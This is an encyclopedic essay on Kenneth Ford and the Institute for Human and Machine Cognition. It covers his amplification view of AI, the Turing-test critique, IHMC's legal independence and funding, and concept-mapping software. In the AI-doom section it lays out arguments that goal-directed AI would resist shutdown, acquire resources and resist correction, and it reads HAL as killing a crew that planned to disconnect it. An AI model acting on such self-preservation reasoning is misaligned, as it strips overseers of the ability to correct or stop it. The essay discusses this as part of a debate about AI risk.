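# Kenneth Ford and the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition

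## Ford's aim for AI and the founding of the institute

Kenneth M. Ford (born 1955) is an American computer scientist. In 1990 he co-founded the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a research laboratory in Pensacola, Florida, and led it until January 2025. IHMC began as part of the University of West Florida (UWF) and left the university's control after a 2003 state law. Its researchers work on artificial intelligence, robots, exoskeletons, software for recording and sharing knowledge, and human performance.

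Ford holds that AI should extend the abilities people already have, much as eyeglasses extend sight, and that the field went wrong when it set out to build an artificial person. He also rejects warnings that superhuman AI threatens humanity, largely because he thinks the machines people fear are ones with human failings, and that there is no good reason to build those.

### From the Navy to a back office in Pensacola

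Ford served in the US Navy from 1976 to 1983. He had started out as a philosophy major, according to *Episode 50* (2017) of STEM-Talk, IHMC's podcast. He earned a master's degree in systems science at UWF in 1984 and, according to Tulane University, received his doctorate in computer science in 1987. He returned to UWF to teach in 1988.

Two years later he and another UWF professor, Alberto Cañas, started the institute. Florida Trend's *Research* (2004) and 850 Business Magazine's *Pensacola's Institute for Human and Machine Cognition* both name them as the founders. In *EntreCon 2016* (2016), Randy Hammer recalled that Morris Marx, then the university's president, walked him over to Ford's office in the 1990s. It was in the back of the campus computer center and not much bigger than a storage room. Marx told Hammer that Ford had won him over by asking for a little at a time. Ford would explain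 what he could do next, do it, and come back with the following step. Marx also admitted that he had never expected the institute to grow as large as it did.

From early on, the institute combined disciplines that universities usually keep separate. In the University of West Florida's *Dr. Ken Ford*, Ford later praised the university for backing interdisciplinary work "well before it was trendy". The mix followed from the institute's goal, which Ford told Florida Trend was to understand human cognition well enough to "leverage and extend it by machine cognition". An engineer building memory aids, for example, has to know how memory fails, which psychologists study. The institute included philosophers because Ford and his closest collaborators regard AI as a branch of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. They want an account of reasoning that holds for any reasoner, human or mechanical,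 and they call this "android epistemology".

Ford left Pensacola temporarily in the late 1990s. According to Tulane University's *Kenneth M. Ford*, NASA asked him in January 1997 to set up and direct a Center of Excellence in Information Technology at its Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, where he also served as associate center director. NASA gave him its Outstanding Leadership Medal in July 1999, and he returned to IHMC the same year. He sat on the National Science Board from 2003 and chaired the NASA Advisory Council from 2008 to 2011. In 2018 he joined the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defense.

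### Birds and aircraft

Ford worked out his view of AI largely with Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist then at the University of Illinois who later joined IHMC. They criticized the Turing test. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a party game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, each try to convince a judge that they are the woman. He proposed putting a machine in the man's place. As most people now understand the test, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a human being after a conversation.

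In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, an invited conference paper of 1995, Hayes and Ford argued that the Turing test was a bad experiment and an even worse goal for AI. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference between it and a person. Researchers cannot use the test to measure progress, because the result depends on the judge's effort and skill, and a near miss counts for nothing. The test also rewards machines for hiding abilities that people lack, such as instant multiplication. In the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's test, the winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed. Some judges there mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs. Hayes and Ford concluded that anyone who set out to pass such a test would end up making "an artificial con artist".

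It bothered Hayes and Ford most that the test led AI researchers to disown their own successes. Critics called expert systems (programs that reproduce a specialist's judgment in one narrow field) "brittle" because they did only the job they were built for, a complaint nobody makes about other machines. Hayes and Ford pointed to cameras, copiers and cars that already used ideas from AI, but whose makers avoided the name because the products did not resemble a thinking person.

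Hayes and Ford drew their alternative from the history of flight. For centuries would-be aviators took the bird as their model, which Hayes and Ford thought reasonable for its time, since nobody knew how birds flew and copying the whole animal was one way to learn which parts mattered. Around 1900 an inventor obtained a US patent on a flying suit with feathers over the wing linkages, and a textbook on airplane design still included flapping wings in 1911. The Wright brothers instead divided flight into separate problems (power for a given weight, lift, lateral stability, control of pitch and yaw) and solved them one by one, using box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins that no bird has. Experimenters discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by working with artificial wings, and only then could anyone recognize it in the wing of a gull.

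Hayes and Ford concluded that engineers should decide what function they want and achieve it by any means that work, while scientists should look for principles that apply to both brains and computers, as aerodynamics applies to both metal and feathered wings. Ford (2019) made the scientific point more tentatively in the abstract of a talk, suggesting that computation may be the air that lifts "the wings of thought".

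The engineering lesson is the better supported of the two, but later AI has complicated it. In 1995 Hayes and Ford allowed that human conversation might always be beyond computers, and they wrote that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless". Conversational programs are now among the most widely used software in the world, and engineers build them through a kind of imitation, training a language model to predict, word by word, text that people wrote. A defender of Ford can answer that this copies human writing, not the workings of the brain, and that people value these programs for inhuman qualities such as speed and breadth. That answer seems right, and it supports his claim about what AI is for. But "stop copying the bird" looks weaker as advice on method than it did in 1995, because copying human output turned out to be a very productive way to build machines that do other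 things.

The Wrights' successors could use equations to calculate whether a wing would hold up an aircraft before anyone flew it. AI has nothing as exact, so engineers usually find out what a new system can do by building and testing it.

### Eyeglasses and fit

Ford's usual example of what AI should do instead of imitating people is a pair of glasses, which help a person see without resembling an eye. In *Cognitive Orthoses* (2015), Ford, Hayes and colleagues described AI systems in the same way. An orthosis, in their usage, corrects or amplifies a capability that a person already has, while a prosthesis replaces one that is missing. A program that helps someone reason through more evidence than they could hold in mind would be a cognitive orthosis, and one that replaces memory lost to injury would be a cognitive prosthesis. Ford had not yet settled on this distinction in 2009, when he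 called eyeglasses "a sort of ocular prosthesis" in the abstract of his lecture *Toward Cognitive Prostheses*.

That abstract also has Ford's clearest definition of human-centered computing, the name he and his colleagues give to their overall approach. It takes what Ford calls a systems view, in which the system to be designed and judged includes the computer, the people who use it, their social arrangements and the physical surroundings. With a new cockpit display, for example, Ford would ask how well the pilot flies with it, while an engineer with the traditional outlook might ask how clever its software is. The strengths of each part of the system should make up for the weaknesses of the others.

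Ford and colleagues wrote that how well an aid fits its user will affect its performance more than any other single characteristic. They distinguished two kinds of fit. Species fit exploits something that most people share; for instance, text of a certain size suits nearly all readers. Individual fit allows for differences between people, as a lens prescription does. The practical reason for the institute's mixed staff is that a programmer alone cannot tell what will suit the user. Ford and colleagues thought cognitive orthoses would be especially useful to older people, since memory and reasoning change with age, and small strokes or injuries can affect them too.

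Eric Neufeld and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan took up the idea in *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses*. They built a tool that lets a person and a program share the initiative in finding the outlines of objects in images, which is a clear case of amplification. Ford's own favorite case, a less clear one, was the match between the world chess champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue. In *What's Wrong With HAL?* (1997), written while Ford was at NASA, he and Hayes suggested seeing the match as a contest between Kasparov and the man who sat across from him and used Deep Blue to choose his moves. They found it remarkable that this man did so well when he knew so little chess.

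But it is hard to see how Deep Blue amplified that man's chess. He contributed next to nothing, and anyone else in his chair would have played just as well. Glasses are useless without a working eye behind them, whereas Deep Blue needed its operator only to move the pieces. If a machine that does the whole job extends whoever switches it on, then every machine extends people, and Ford can no longer distinguish helping people from replacing them. Ford could say that society as a whole gains the ability, and he and Hayes do say that a cheap chess program lets anyone play close to master level, but that is a different benefit from the one eyeglasses give.

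Unlike glasses, a program that thinks for its user can also erode the user's skills. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, such as doing arithmetic or flying an airplane, from basic abilities such as working memory. People acquire skills through practice, so someone who hands the practice to an AI system will almost certainly lose some of the skill or never gain it. Ford could accommodate this by counting the loss as a case of bad fit and asking designers to leave the practice to the person. But an aid can work very well today and still leave its user less able next year. Designers of human-centered systems will miss this decline unless they test the person alone as well as with the machine.

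Sergei Nirenburg, whose position is closer to Ford's, raised an objection in *Cognitive Systems* (2017). He also wants AI that works with people, but he thinks it must be more like people than AI that replaces them. He compared two kinds of translation software. Google Translate works alone, and a human editor corrects the result. A real assistant, which Nirenburg observed did not exist in 2017, would lead the translator through difficult passages, offer choices, ask when it was unsure, and perhaps point out that a stray mention of Charles Ryder alludes to *Brideshead Revisited*. To do that, it must understand the translator's language, needs and beliefs.

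Ford can accept much of this. He and Hayes objected to pretense, and an assistant can understand what a translator finds hard without pretending to be a translator. Ford and Nirenburg still disagree about method, because Nirenburg wants machines to reproduce how people understand and learn, as well as the results. Language models so far don't clearly support either view. Their designers did not model human understanding as Nirenburg recommended, but the programs work with translators in many of the ways he described.

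### The case against AI doom

Hayes and Ford first dealt with fears of superintelligence in a footnote to the 1995 paper. They wrote that these fears seem to assume a machine that has "superhuman political ambition" and is open to human moral temptation. They added that building such a machine might be unwise, but that nobody has to build one.

Two years later they expanded on this with the example of HAL, the ship's computer that turns against the crew in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On their reading, HAL's designers gave it the capacity for empathy and other emotional reactions so that it could take part in the small society on board. Its orders then forced it to keep secrets from its friends and lie to them. When the astronaut Dave Bowman caught it in a small lie, suspicion grew on both sides until HAL became paranoid. They wrote that "HAL was built to be too human" and contrasted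 it with Deep Blue, which had no agenda of its own and only found good chess moves.

By 2015 the fears had famous spokesmen, among them Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and Ford began to answer them in public. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *Fears of AI run amok just like fears of first human flight* (2015) he repeated the point about HAL and added a second argument from aviation. Experts had first called flight impossible. Once aircraft flew, he said, people called them too dangerous, and by the 1920s lobbyists in capitals around the world were trying to outlaw flight. AI had gone through the same change, from "you can't" to "you shouldn't". The 2015 editorial opens with the same comparison. Ford made it again in January lectures in Ocala and Pensacola, after Musk had warned a meeting of governors about robots killing people in the street. According to the announcement *Video of Ken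 Ford's lecture on AI now available*, he also proposed there that "AI" should stand for amplified intelligence. He has kept up the subject since leaving the chief executive's post, for example with the psychiatrist Dave Rabin in Your Brain Explained's *Will AI Products Save Humanity or Destroy It?*

In his 2019 abstract, Ford mentioned the claim that AI is apocalyptically dangerous but said that his purpose was not "to go into these arguments", only to point out the parallel with aviation. The parallel shows that people have sometimes feared a technology that turned out well, but other fears have come true. Ford and colleagues list splitting the atom among the technologies that went from impossible to forbidden, and people who feared nuclear weapons in 1940 had reason to. Whether AI is more like the airplane or the bomb depends on the arguments Ford set aside.

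The historical claim is also poorly supported. Ford and colleagues give no source for the lobbyists of the 1920s. They name no lobbyist or bill, and only imply that the country was the United States. Aircraft did cause alarm between the wars, much of it about bombing. But the main American aviation law of the decade, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, set up licenses for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft. It did not ban flying by those who met its standards. If flight is a precedent for AI, it supports regulation at least as well as it supports calm.

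The argument from HAL has a deeper problem, because the best-known arguments for AI risk do not depend on the machine being like a human. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made one such argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system that is good at choosing actions to achieve a goal, however dull the goal, will do better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It will usually do better with more money, computing power or materials, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to resist correction, because if people changed its goal, the old one would go unachieved. The danger comes from competence combined with a goal that leaves out something people care about, and does not require ambition, resentment or temptation.

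One can even read HAL this way. HAL had a mission to complete and orders to conceal the mission's purpose, and the crew were planning to disconnect it. A planner with no feelings might have reached the same conclusion about the crew. Ford and Hayes mention the conflicting orders but blame HAL's emotions.

Ford and his colleagues could have given a better answer by drawing on what they wrote about Deep Blue. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument applies to systems that pursue goals in the wider world. A chess program that only evaluates positions doesn't do this, and if engineers built only such tools, the argument would apply to far fewer systems. But Ford's later slogan weakens this answer. In 2015 he and his colleagues predicted that computers would become "our amplifiers and teammates", and said that this had already begun. Unlike an amplifier, which has no goals, a teammate must have some,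 or at least act as if it did, because a good partner notices what the joint task requires and does it without being asked.

Ford and colleagues attributed the fear of mechanical rivals to "some futurist thinkers", but the magazine issue in which they wrote suggests that AI researchers were concerned too. In AI Magazine's *Vol. 36 No. 4* (2015), their editorial came directly after an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Its signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. A longer article by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark on the same priorities appeared later in the issue. People can want research on robustness without expecting catastrophe, but these signatories built AI systems for a living and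 thought that making them beneficial was an unsolved research problem.

In 2015 Ford and colleagues predicted that computers would become amplifiers and teammates rather than "doing our thinking for us". The results so far are mixed. By 2026 a great many people use AI as an amplifier, to check a draft or explore a question. But companies also sell AI agents, which take a goal from the user, plan the steps, operate other software and return the finished work. The user can end up only stating the goal and accepting the result, a role close to that of the man who moved Deep Blue's pieces, though an agent has much more freedom of action than Deep Blue had.

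Ford can fairly answer some of this, because he never said that machines would stay weak. Hayes and Ford wrote in 1995 of "superhumanly intelligent artifacts" that people would use to support their own thinking, so a very capable AI system doesn't contradict their view. Their view is about what people should build AI for, and someone can hold it as consistently in 2026 as in 1995 and use it to criticize the agent-builders. But this reply turns a forecast into a recommendation, which is much less reassuring. Companies may not follow it, and a powerful system meant as a teammate may not pursue what its human partners want. Ford would need a separate argument to show otherwise, and neither the 1995 paper nor the 2015 editorial contains one.

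## Independence from the university, the Ocala laboratory and the funding

By 2003 IHMC had a staff of 98 and current awards worth more than $23 million, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition* (2003), a staff analysis of the bill that would separate IHMC from UWF. Most of its people already worked off campus, in two leased buildings in downtown Pensacola. Legally, though, IHMC was still one of 512 centers and institutes at Florida's state universities, and Ford reported to UWF's president.

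According to the Florida Senate's *Florida Institute of Human and Machine Cognition* (2003), IHMC counted as a state agency, so it had to follow state guidelines on salaries and benefits and put contracts out to competitive bidding. Ford told Florida Trend that the chief advantage of leaving the university was "entrepreneurial flexibility". He wanted to be able to make unusual research agreements, license technology to companies, form ties with other Florida universities and recruit the best scientists. State pay guidelines were a handicap in recruiting, since IHMC was competing with private industry for computer scientists.

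UWF could lose royalties on IHMC's inventions, any part of its own state budget that moved with the institute, and income from "overhead", which universities charge research sponsors for the use of their buildings and staff. Florida universities passed on only part of this overhead to the institutes that earned it. The Florida House of Representatives' staff could not put a figure on any of these losses, but they pointed out that Florida State University had earned more than $170 million from the cancer drug Taxol since 1992. IHMC had nothing comparable, but it did have two patented inventions that Florida Trend described in 2004 as ready for commercialization: a cockpit display called OZ and CmapTools, a program for drawing diagrams of knowledge.

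There is little sign that the university resisted the change. Florida Trend quoted two UWF trustees, both in favor, and reported no opposition. K.C. Clark expected the change to bring the state more private and federal contracts, and JoAnn Morgan, a longtime NASA executive, thought IHMC would compete better for grants. Two House committees and two subcommittees passed the bill with no votes against it. The governor approved it on July 16, 2003, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 315* (2003).

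### What independence means

The Florida Legislature's *HB 0315* (2003) added section 1004.447 to the state statutes, which created a not-for-profit corporation, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Inc., "established at the University of West Florida". The separation from the university took another year. The university and the new corporation made an affiliation agreement dated April 30, 2004, and the Board of Governors, which oversees Florida's public universities, approved the agreement and the corporation's articles on July 22.

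The law put a board of 15 unpaid directors in charge. The chair of the Board of Governors, the chair of UWF's trustees and UWF's president held seats by office, and each could send a designee. Three more directors represented state universities. The other nine came from the public and could not work for the state or its universities. The governor and the leaders of the two legislative chambers chose ten of the first twelve appointed directors, and the chair of UWF's trustees chose the other two. After those initial terms, the directors themselves voted on renewing one another's terms and filling vacancies, which left state politicians with much less say over later boards.

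Ford got most of the freedom he had asked for. The directors appoint a chief executive and can dismiss them at will. Subject to the directors' approval, the chief executive sets up research programs, controls the budget, hires staff and sets their pay. The corporation can hold patents in its own name, but it must make written agreements about any share due to a university. It is exempt from chapter 287 of the statutes, which governs state purchasing.

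IHMC can run its own affairs, but UWF kept two strong forms of control. IHMC may not offer academic credit or degrees without the university's approval, so it cannot become a rival school on its own. And if the affiliation agreement ends, UWF takes back all the property it leased to IHMC, along with any facilities the institute has built or acquired since. The Florida Board of Governors' *Minutes* (2004) record a related change, made when the board approved the articles, under which IHMC's assets would go to UWF rather than to UWF's foundation if the corporation dissolved.

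The state also kept some control over the institute. IHMC shares the state's legal protection against lawsuits, and in return its officers and employees must follow the ethics code for public officials. Its meetings and records are open in principle, though a later section of the statutes exempts trade secrets, proprietary research and the identities of donors. An outside accountant must audit the corporation every year. Senate staff noticed that an early draft of the law did not require IHMC to act in the state's best interest, and the final version required UWF's trustees to certify each year that it was doing so. The Florida Board of Governors' *Agreement* (2004) required IHMC to give the same assurance itself.

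The legislature loosened several of these ties in 2025. Senate Bill 312 passed the Senate 37–0 and the House 112–0, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 312* (2025), and took effect on July 1. Under the amended *Florida Statute 1004.447* (2025), IHMC's own directors approve any new subsidiary, which previously needed the Board of Governors' consent. A tenth public director replaces the chair of UWF's trustees on IHMC's board, which still has 15 members.

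Legislators added the board change to the bill in committee. A March 10 amendment removed the chair's seat, and a March 25 amendment gave UWF's trustees the initial appointment of the new public director, according to the Florida Senate's *Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Inc* (2025). This was a poor trade for the university, which gave up a seat it would have held as long as the law stood and received one initial appointment. After that, the directors vote on the seat as they do on the others.

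The larger change is that IHMC now certifies its own compliance each year, which UWF's trustees used to do. The trustees' check may not have been very thorough. Minutes in an August agenda from the University of West Florida (2025) show their audit committee approving a certification unanimously on a motion from one of its members. But the check did require someone outside the institute to vouch for its compliance. The annual audit remains, and UWF's trustees, the Board of Governors and the state's Auditor General can still demand any information about the institute's operations. The Florida House of Representatives' *Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Inc* (2025) describes the overall effect as "greater independence", which is fair, since nearly every change moved a decision from UWF or the state to IHMC.

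### Ocala and the new buildings

The 2003 law let IHMC form partnerships with other universities, and the institute used this freedom to expand beyond the Panhandle. In January 2010 it opened a 28,000-square-foot research site in Ocala, which lies between Gainesville, Orlando and Tampa, where three of the state's largest public universities have their main campuses. By the time it submitted its 2018–19 budget request, IHMC had formal research ties with all three, as well as with UWF, Florida Atlantic University, the private Florida Institute of Technology and the Moffitt Cancer Center in Tampa. It also began joint research with the Veterans Administration in Tampa in 2013.

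The Ocala laboratory has remained much smaller than the Pensacola site. When 850 Business Magazine profiled the institute, about 15 people worked in Ocala and around 100 in Pensacola. The Ocala staff includes computer scientists, engineers and linguists, and much of their research concerns language. They work on programs that extract meaning from text, on detecting the ways people manipulate one another online, and on judging a speaker's physical state from the sound of their voice.

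The voice research fits Ford's idea of AI especially well. A program that detected fatigue in a speaker's voice could warn the speaker or a colleague without having to hold a conversation or pass for a person. Hayes and Ford's doubts about conversational machines were therefore no reason for IHMC to avoid research on language.

IHMC also kept building in Pensacola. According to Barrett's *IHMC Dedicates The Levin Center For Research*, it dedicated the 30,000-square-foot Levin Center in 2016, when the lawyer Fred Levin gave the institute $1 million. In 2024 it opened a $40 million complex for research on health, aging and human performance. A grant from Triumph Gulf Coast, which distributes money BP paid after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, covered part of the cost. As the law is worded, UWF would take over both buildings if the affiliation agreement ended.

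### Where the money comes from

IHMC gets its money mainly from research grants and contracts, most of them federal. According to the Florida House of Representatives' analysis, IHMC projected before the separation that in 2002–03 it would spend $8.0 million from grants and contracts, nearly four-fifths of the total, and $2.2 million from the state. Florida Senate staff put state funding that year lower, at about $1.6 million, up from $1,194,937 the year before. In 2004 IHMC had 30 to 40 projects under way, nearly all with federal money.

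The $23 million in awards that House staff reported in 2003 was the total sponsors had committed at the time, not one year's income, since research grants often run for several years. The institute's tax filings are a better guide to its later growth. In the year to June 2022, IHMC took in $28.3 million and spent $26.5 million, according to Intellispect's *Florida Institute For Human And Machine Cognition*, and its revenue had grown by an average of 8.3% a year over the preceding eight years. That implies income of roughly $15 million at the start of the period, so revenue nearly doubled during Ford's last decade or so in charge.

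For the 2025 filing year, Impala's *Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition Inc* gives revenue of $33.2 million and an operating budget of $32.1 million. The difference, about 3% of revenue, offers little protection if a large contract ends or a sponsor pays late. Holdings' *Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition* lists assets of $63.8 million, but an institute cannot readily use laboratories to pay salaries, especially when the law reserves those laboratories for someone else.

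IHMC was freed from Florida's purchasing law in 2003, but it still has to account to the federal government for how it spends federal money. Its *Independent Auditor's Report* for the year to June 2024 includes a separate report on whether the institute complied with the rules of its major federal program.

The institute has also continued to seek money from the state. In September 2014 it was asking for $3.5 million to expand its work in Pensacola and Ocala, according to the Florida Board of Governors (2014). For 2018–19 it requested $6.7 million in recurring funds, which the state would normally renew each year. The Florida Board of Governors' *Moffitt Cancer Center & the Institute of Human and Machine Cognition* lists cognitive assistance, computer security, exoskeletons and the protection of critical infrastructure among the purposes. The legislature decides how much of these requests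 to grant. IHMC later asked for $2,227,426 to reduce flooding around its new health research complex, according to the Florida Senate's *Local Funding Initiative Request* for 2024–25.

A recurring general appropriation from the state can be valuable to a research institute even when the amount is small, because the chief executive can use it to keep a good researcher between grants or try an idea that no agency has asked for. A federal sponsor pays for a particular project, and the money stops when the project ends.

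### Whether defense sponsors set the agenda

By 2002, IHMC's research partners included the Army, Navy and Air Force, NASA, the National Science Foundation and companies such as Boeing, IBM and Procter & Gamble. Its sponsors have included DARPA, the Office of Naval Research, the research laboratories of the Army and Air Force, and civilian agencies such as the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy.

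IHMC came closest to answering concerns about this money in the 850 Business Magazine profile. The magazine reported that researchers could follow their own interests as long as the resulting technology helped people, and that they did not develop weapons, for example. Sharon Heise, then an associate director, was open about the military side, saying that the staff enjoyed doing work with "a tangible impact on society and national security".

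A rule against weapons still allows a lot of military work. A cockpit display is not a weapon, but it can make a combat pilot more effective, and the same is true of almost anything that helps a soldier see, decide or carry equipment. Ford's view of AI suits the armed forces well, because they employ many people who do difficult jobs under strain and will pay to have them perform better.

The researchers' freedom does not settle whether the institute is independent of its funders. Scientists who depend on grants can propose any project, but they can carry out only those that someone agrees to fund. A defense agency can influence an institute's agenda without giving orders, by funding proposals about pilots and leaving the researchers to find money elsewhere for those about pensioners. Ford and his colleagues thought that older people stood to gain especially from cognitive aids, so they had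 reason to care which proposals were funded.

The projects give mixed evidence of the sponsors' influence. Those that Florida Trend described in 2004 included OZ, which was for pilots, and a free-floating robotic assistant for astronauts. But IHMC was also developing Chester, an animated pill that gave advice about medications, and CmapTools has no particular connection with the military. Ford's basic idea probably owes little to defense sponsors, since he and Hayes developed it in an academic dispute about the Turing test. Defense money more likely affected whose abilities the institute worked on, and in what order.

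How IHMC finishes its projects may matter as much for Ford's view as who pays for them. Heise told the magazine that the institute's work runs from basic research to prototypes. After that, it relies on what it calls a transition partner, such as NASA, Boeing or Honda, to bring the technology into use. This is a sensible division of labor for a staff of little more than a hundred. But Ford wants to judge a technology by how well people perform with it. Some of the most important results, such as whether users lose their own skills, may take years to appear, and by then another organization usually has the prototype.

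### After Ford

Ford stepped down as chief executive in January 2025, after more than 34 years, and took an emeritus role. His successor, Morley Stone, was already IHMC's chief strategic partnership officer. According to *Dr. Ken Ford steps down as IHMC CEO* on Rick's Blog, Stone holds a doctorate in biochemistry and managed research programs at DARPA from 2003 to 2006. He was the first chief scientist of the Air Force Research Laboratory's Human Performance Wing and later became the laboratory's chief technology officer. He then headed research at Ohio State University.

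Julie Sheppard, the lawyer who had helped manage the separation from UWF, also gave up her post as IHMC's general counsel and moved to an advisory role. She had previously been the university's general counsel, and in 2004 she presented the new corporation's agreement to the Board of Governors. Stephanie Tillery Rothfeder succeeded her at IHMC, and Cassie Guilliams became chief operating officer.

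Stone promised continuity and named three main areas of work: AI and computing; robotics and exoskeletons; and "healthspan, resilience, and performance". The third is close to his own field at the Air Force laboratory. It could move IHMC further toward medicine, which would suit its new building, or toward the fitness and endurance of troops. Much of the underlying science is the same, so the institute may be able to pursue both.

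IHMC remains part of the state system despite its greater freedom. In March 2026 the Florida Board of Governors' *Update on Institute for Human and Machine Cognition* (2026) described it as a research institute of that system, and Jay Patel, the board's designee among IHMC's directors, was due to report on its activities. That August the Florida Board of Governors' *SUS Audits Summary* (2026) listed a "significant deficiency" at the institute. Outside accountants had found that its billing and recording of revenue departed from standard practice. The term means a weakness that deserves the directors' attention but is less severe than a "material weakness". It does not imply that anyone misused money. Still, accurate billing matters a great deal to an institute that earns most of its income from sponsored projects, and since July 2025 IHMC has been responsible for certifying its own compliance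 with the law.

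## Software for thinking and for working in teams

CmapTools, one of the inventions IHMC brought when it left the university, is a program for drawing concept maps. A concept map is a diagram in which short phrases name ideas and labeled lines connect them, so that two connected ideas and the label between them form a sentence. Joseph Novak, an education researcher at Cornell University, devised the method with his students in 1972 while studying how children's understanding of science changed as they grew. He relied on the psychologist David Ausubel's theory that people learn best when they connect new material to what they already know instead of memorizing it word for word.

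### Concept maps and CmapTools

Suppose a student draws a concept map about water on Mars. She writes "Mars" at the top, where Novak put the most general idea, and draws two lines down from it, both labeled "has", to "a thin atmosphere" and "dry river channels". She then connects both to "liquid water on the surface", labeling the line from the atmosphere "cannot preserve" and the line from the channels "are evidence of past". The map now contains four short sentences, and the last two look hard to reconcile. To explain how water once flowed on a planet that cannot keep it, she has to add a new idea, such as an earlier, thicker atmosphere. A teacher can also see where a student has gone wrong, because a mistaken belief shows up as a wrong label on a particular line.

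Concept maps can be drawn with pencil and paper, but IHMC co-founder Alberto Cañas and his colleagues added functions that paper lacks. In CmapTools, a user can attach photographs, videos, web pages or other maps to any idea and open them from small icons beneath it. A large subject can therefore be split across dozens of linked maps, each small enough to read. Users can save their maps on a shared server, where other people can comment on them or edit them at the same time. For schools, Cañas and his colleagues also designed a "knowledge soup", a shared pool of sentences taken from students' maps. Each student sees classmates' sentences on related ideas, but not their whole maps, and can question any sentence that seems wrong.

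IHMC also used concept maps to record what experts know. In the 1990s Ford, Cañas and colleagues built an expert system that helped diagnose heart disease from nuclear scans. They used a cardiologist's concept maps to explain its conclusions, so a doctor who doubted a diagnosis could look up the medical ideas behind it.

In a larger project at NASA's Ames Research Center, mainly between 1998 and 2001, the planetary scientist Geoffrey Briggs worked with Cañas, Novak and others on a library of maps about the exploration of Mars. According to Briggs, Cañas and colleagues (2004), they wanted to build the library for public education, improve the software as they went, and put the maps on the internet. They linked the maps to one another and to outside websites, so a visitor could start with a broad question and follow it down to the details. While scientists were still debating where future missions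 should land, Cabrol and Briggs (1999) planned to use IHMC's map browser to give the public access to the data on possible landing sites.

The Mars library is a good example of what Ford means by extending a person's abilities. The software arranged the scientists' knowledge so that other people could find their way around it. It needed no expertise of its own about Mars, and visitors still had to do the thinking. But measuring how much visitors learned was not one of the project's three aims, so the evidence that concept maps help has to come from elsewhere.

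*Learning With Concept and Knowledge Maps* (Nesbit and Adesope, 2006) combined 67 comparisons from 55 studies. An update raised the total to 142 comparisons from about 118 studies, with 11,814 learners. On average, learners who used concept maps scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than those who learned in some other way. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with maps did better than about 72% of the comparison group. Making a map helped more (0.72) than studying someone else's (0.43).

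The benefit of concept maps depends heavily on what they are compared with. *Learning with concept maps* (2023), a research summary for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht, reports that in the update they had an advantage of 1.05 standard deviations over lectures and class discussions, but only 0.29 over studying a text. Part of the larger advantage probably comes from giving students something to do, as many other exercises would. The smaller figure is a better guide to what the diagram itself contributes, and it is still a useful gain for such an inexpensive technique.

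Some evidence also counts against the method. In 2011 the psychologists Jeffrey Karpicke and Janell Blunt asked students to learn from a science text. Some drew a concept map with the text in front of them, while others put the text away and practiced recalling it. A week later the students who had practiced recall did better, even when the test was to draw a concept map. In later experiments Blunt and Karpicke found that students also learned well when they drew their maps from memory. Making a map can therefore spare a student some of the remembering, and she learns less when it does. Any cognitive orthosis carries this risk of lost practice, but teachers can avoid it here by having students draw their maps without the text.

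These studies all test concept mapping as a method and provide little evidence that software adds anything. The update found the same average benefit, 0.60, for static maps and for interactive maps, which learners changed on a computer. It had only 24 interactive comparisons and 105 static ones, drawn from different studies, so it could have missed a modest difference. The comparisons also did not isolate the distinctive features of CmapTools, such as attaching documents and sharing maps between schools. IHMC can fairly say that it built a good tool for a method that works, but showing that the program helps people think better than paper does would require a direct comparison.

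### Automation as a team player

Software that acts on its own is harder to work with than a concept map, which stays as its author left it, because people need to know what the software is doing and what it will do next. IHMC's researchers have studied this problem under the name "human-machine teaming" since at least the early 2000s.

Their best-known statement of it is Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. Three of the five authors (Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich) worked at IHMC, and the article appeared in a magazine column that Ford edited with Hoffman and Hayes. The article starts with what people need to work together. They must agree, usually without saying so, to pursue a shared aim and to warn the others before dropping out. They must be able to predict one another's actions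 and redirect one another when conditions change. They also need "common ground", meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share.

Team members have to work constantly to maintain common ground. Researchers watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called the man to make sure.

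Automation often does worse than that display. When ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift without alerting the crew, whereas a good human copilot would mention that the controls were getting heavy. The pilots may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches its limit and they have to take over a badly balanced aircraft. Engineers usually respond by adding an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues pointed out that such alarms tend to go off too early, so that crews hear them constantly, or too late to help.

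In the article, Klein and colleagues call for much more than a helpful display. An agent should be able to model its partners' intentions, negotiate over goals, and signal when it is "unable or unwilling" to take full part. An agent that can be unwilling is very different from an aid such as eyeglasses, and they acknowledged that their challenges lay close to the line between copying human abilities and extending them. They also thought that no machine then in prospect could fully meet the challenges, and that agents might one day join a team as a young child or novice does.

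Language models have made some of this easier, because a person can now discuss a plan with an agent in ordinary English, but the agent's actions are still hard to predict. Klein and colleagues warned that making agents more adaptable could make them less predictable, and an agent that can work through a long task on its own is useful largely because nobody has to specify the steps.

### Coactive design

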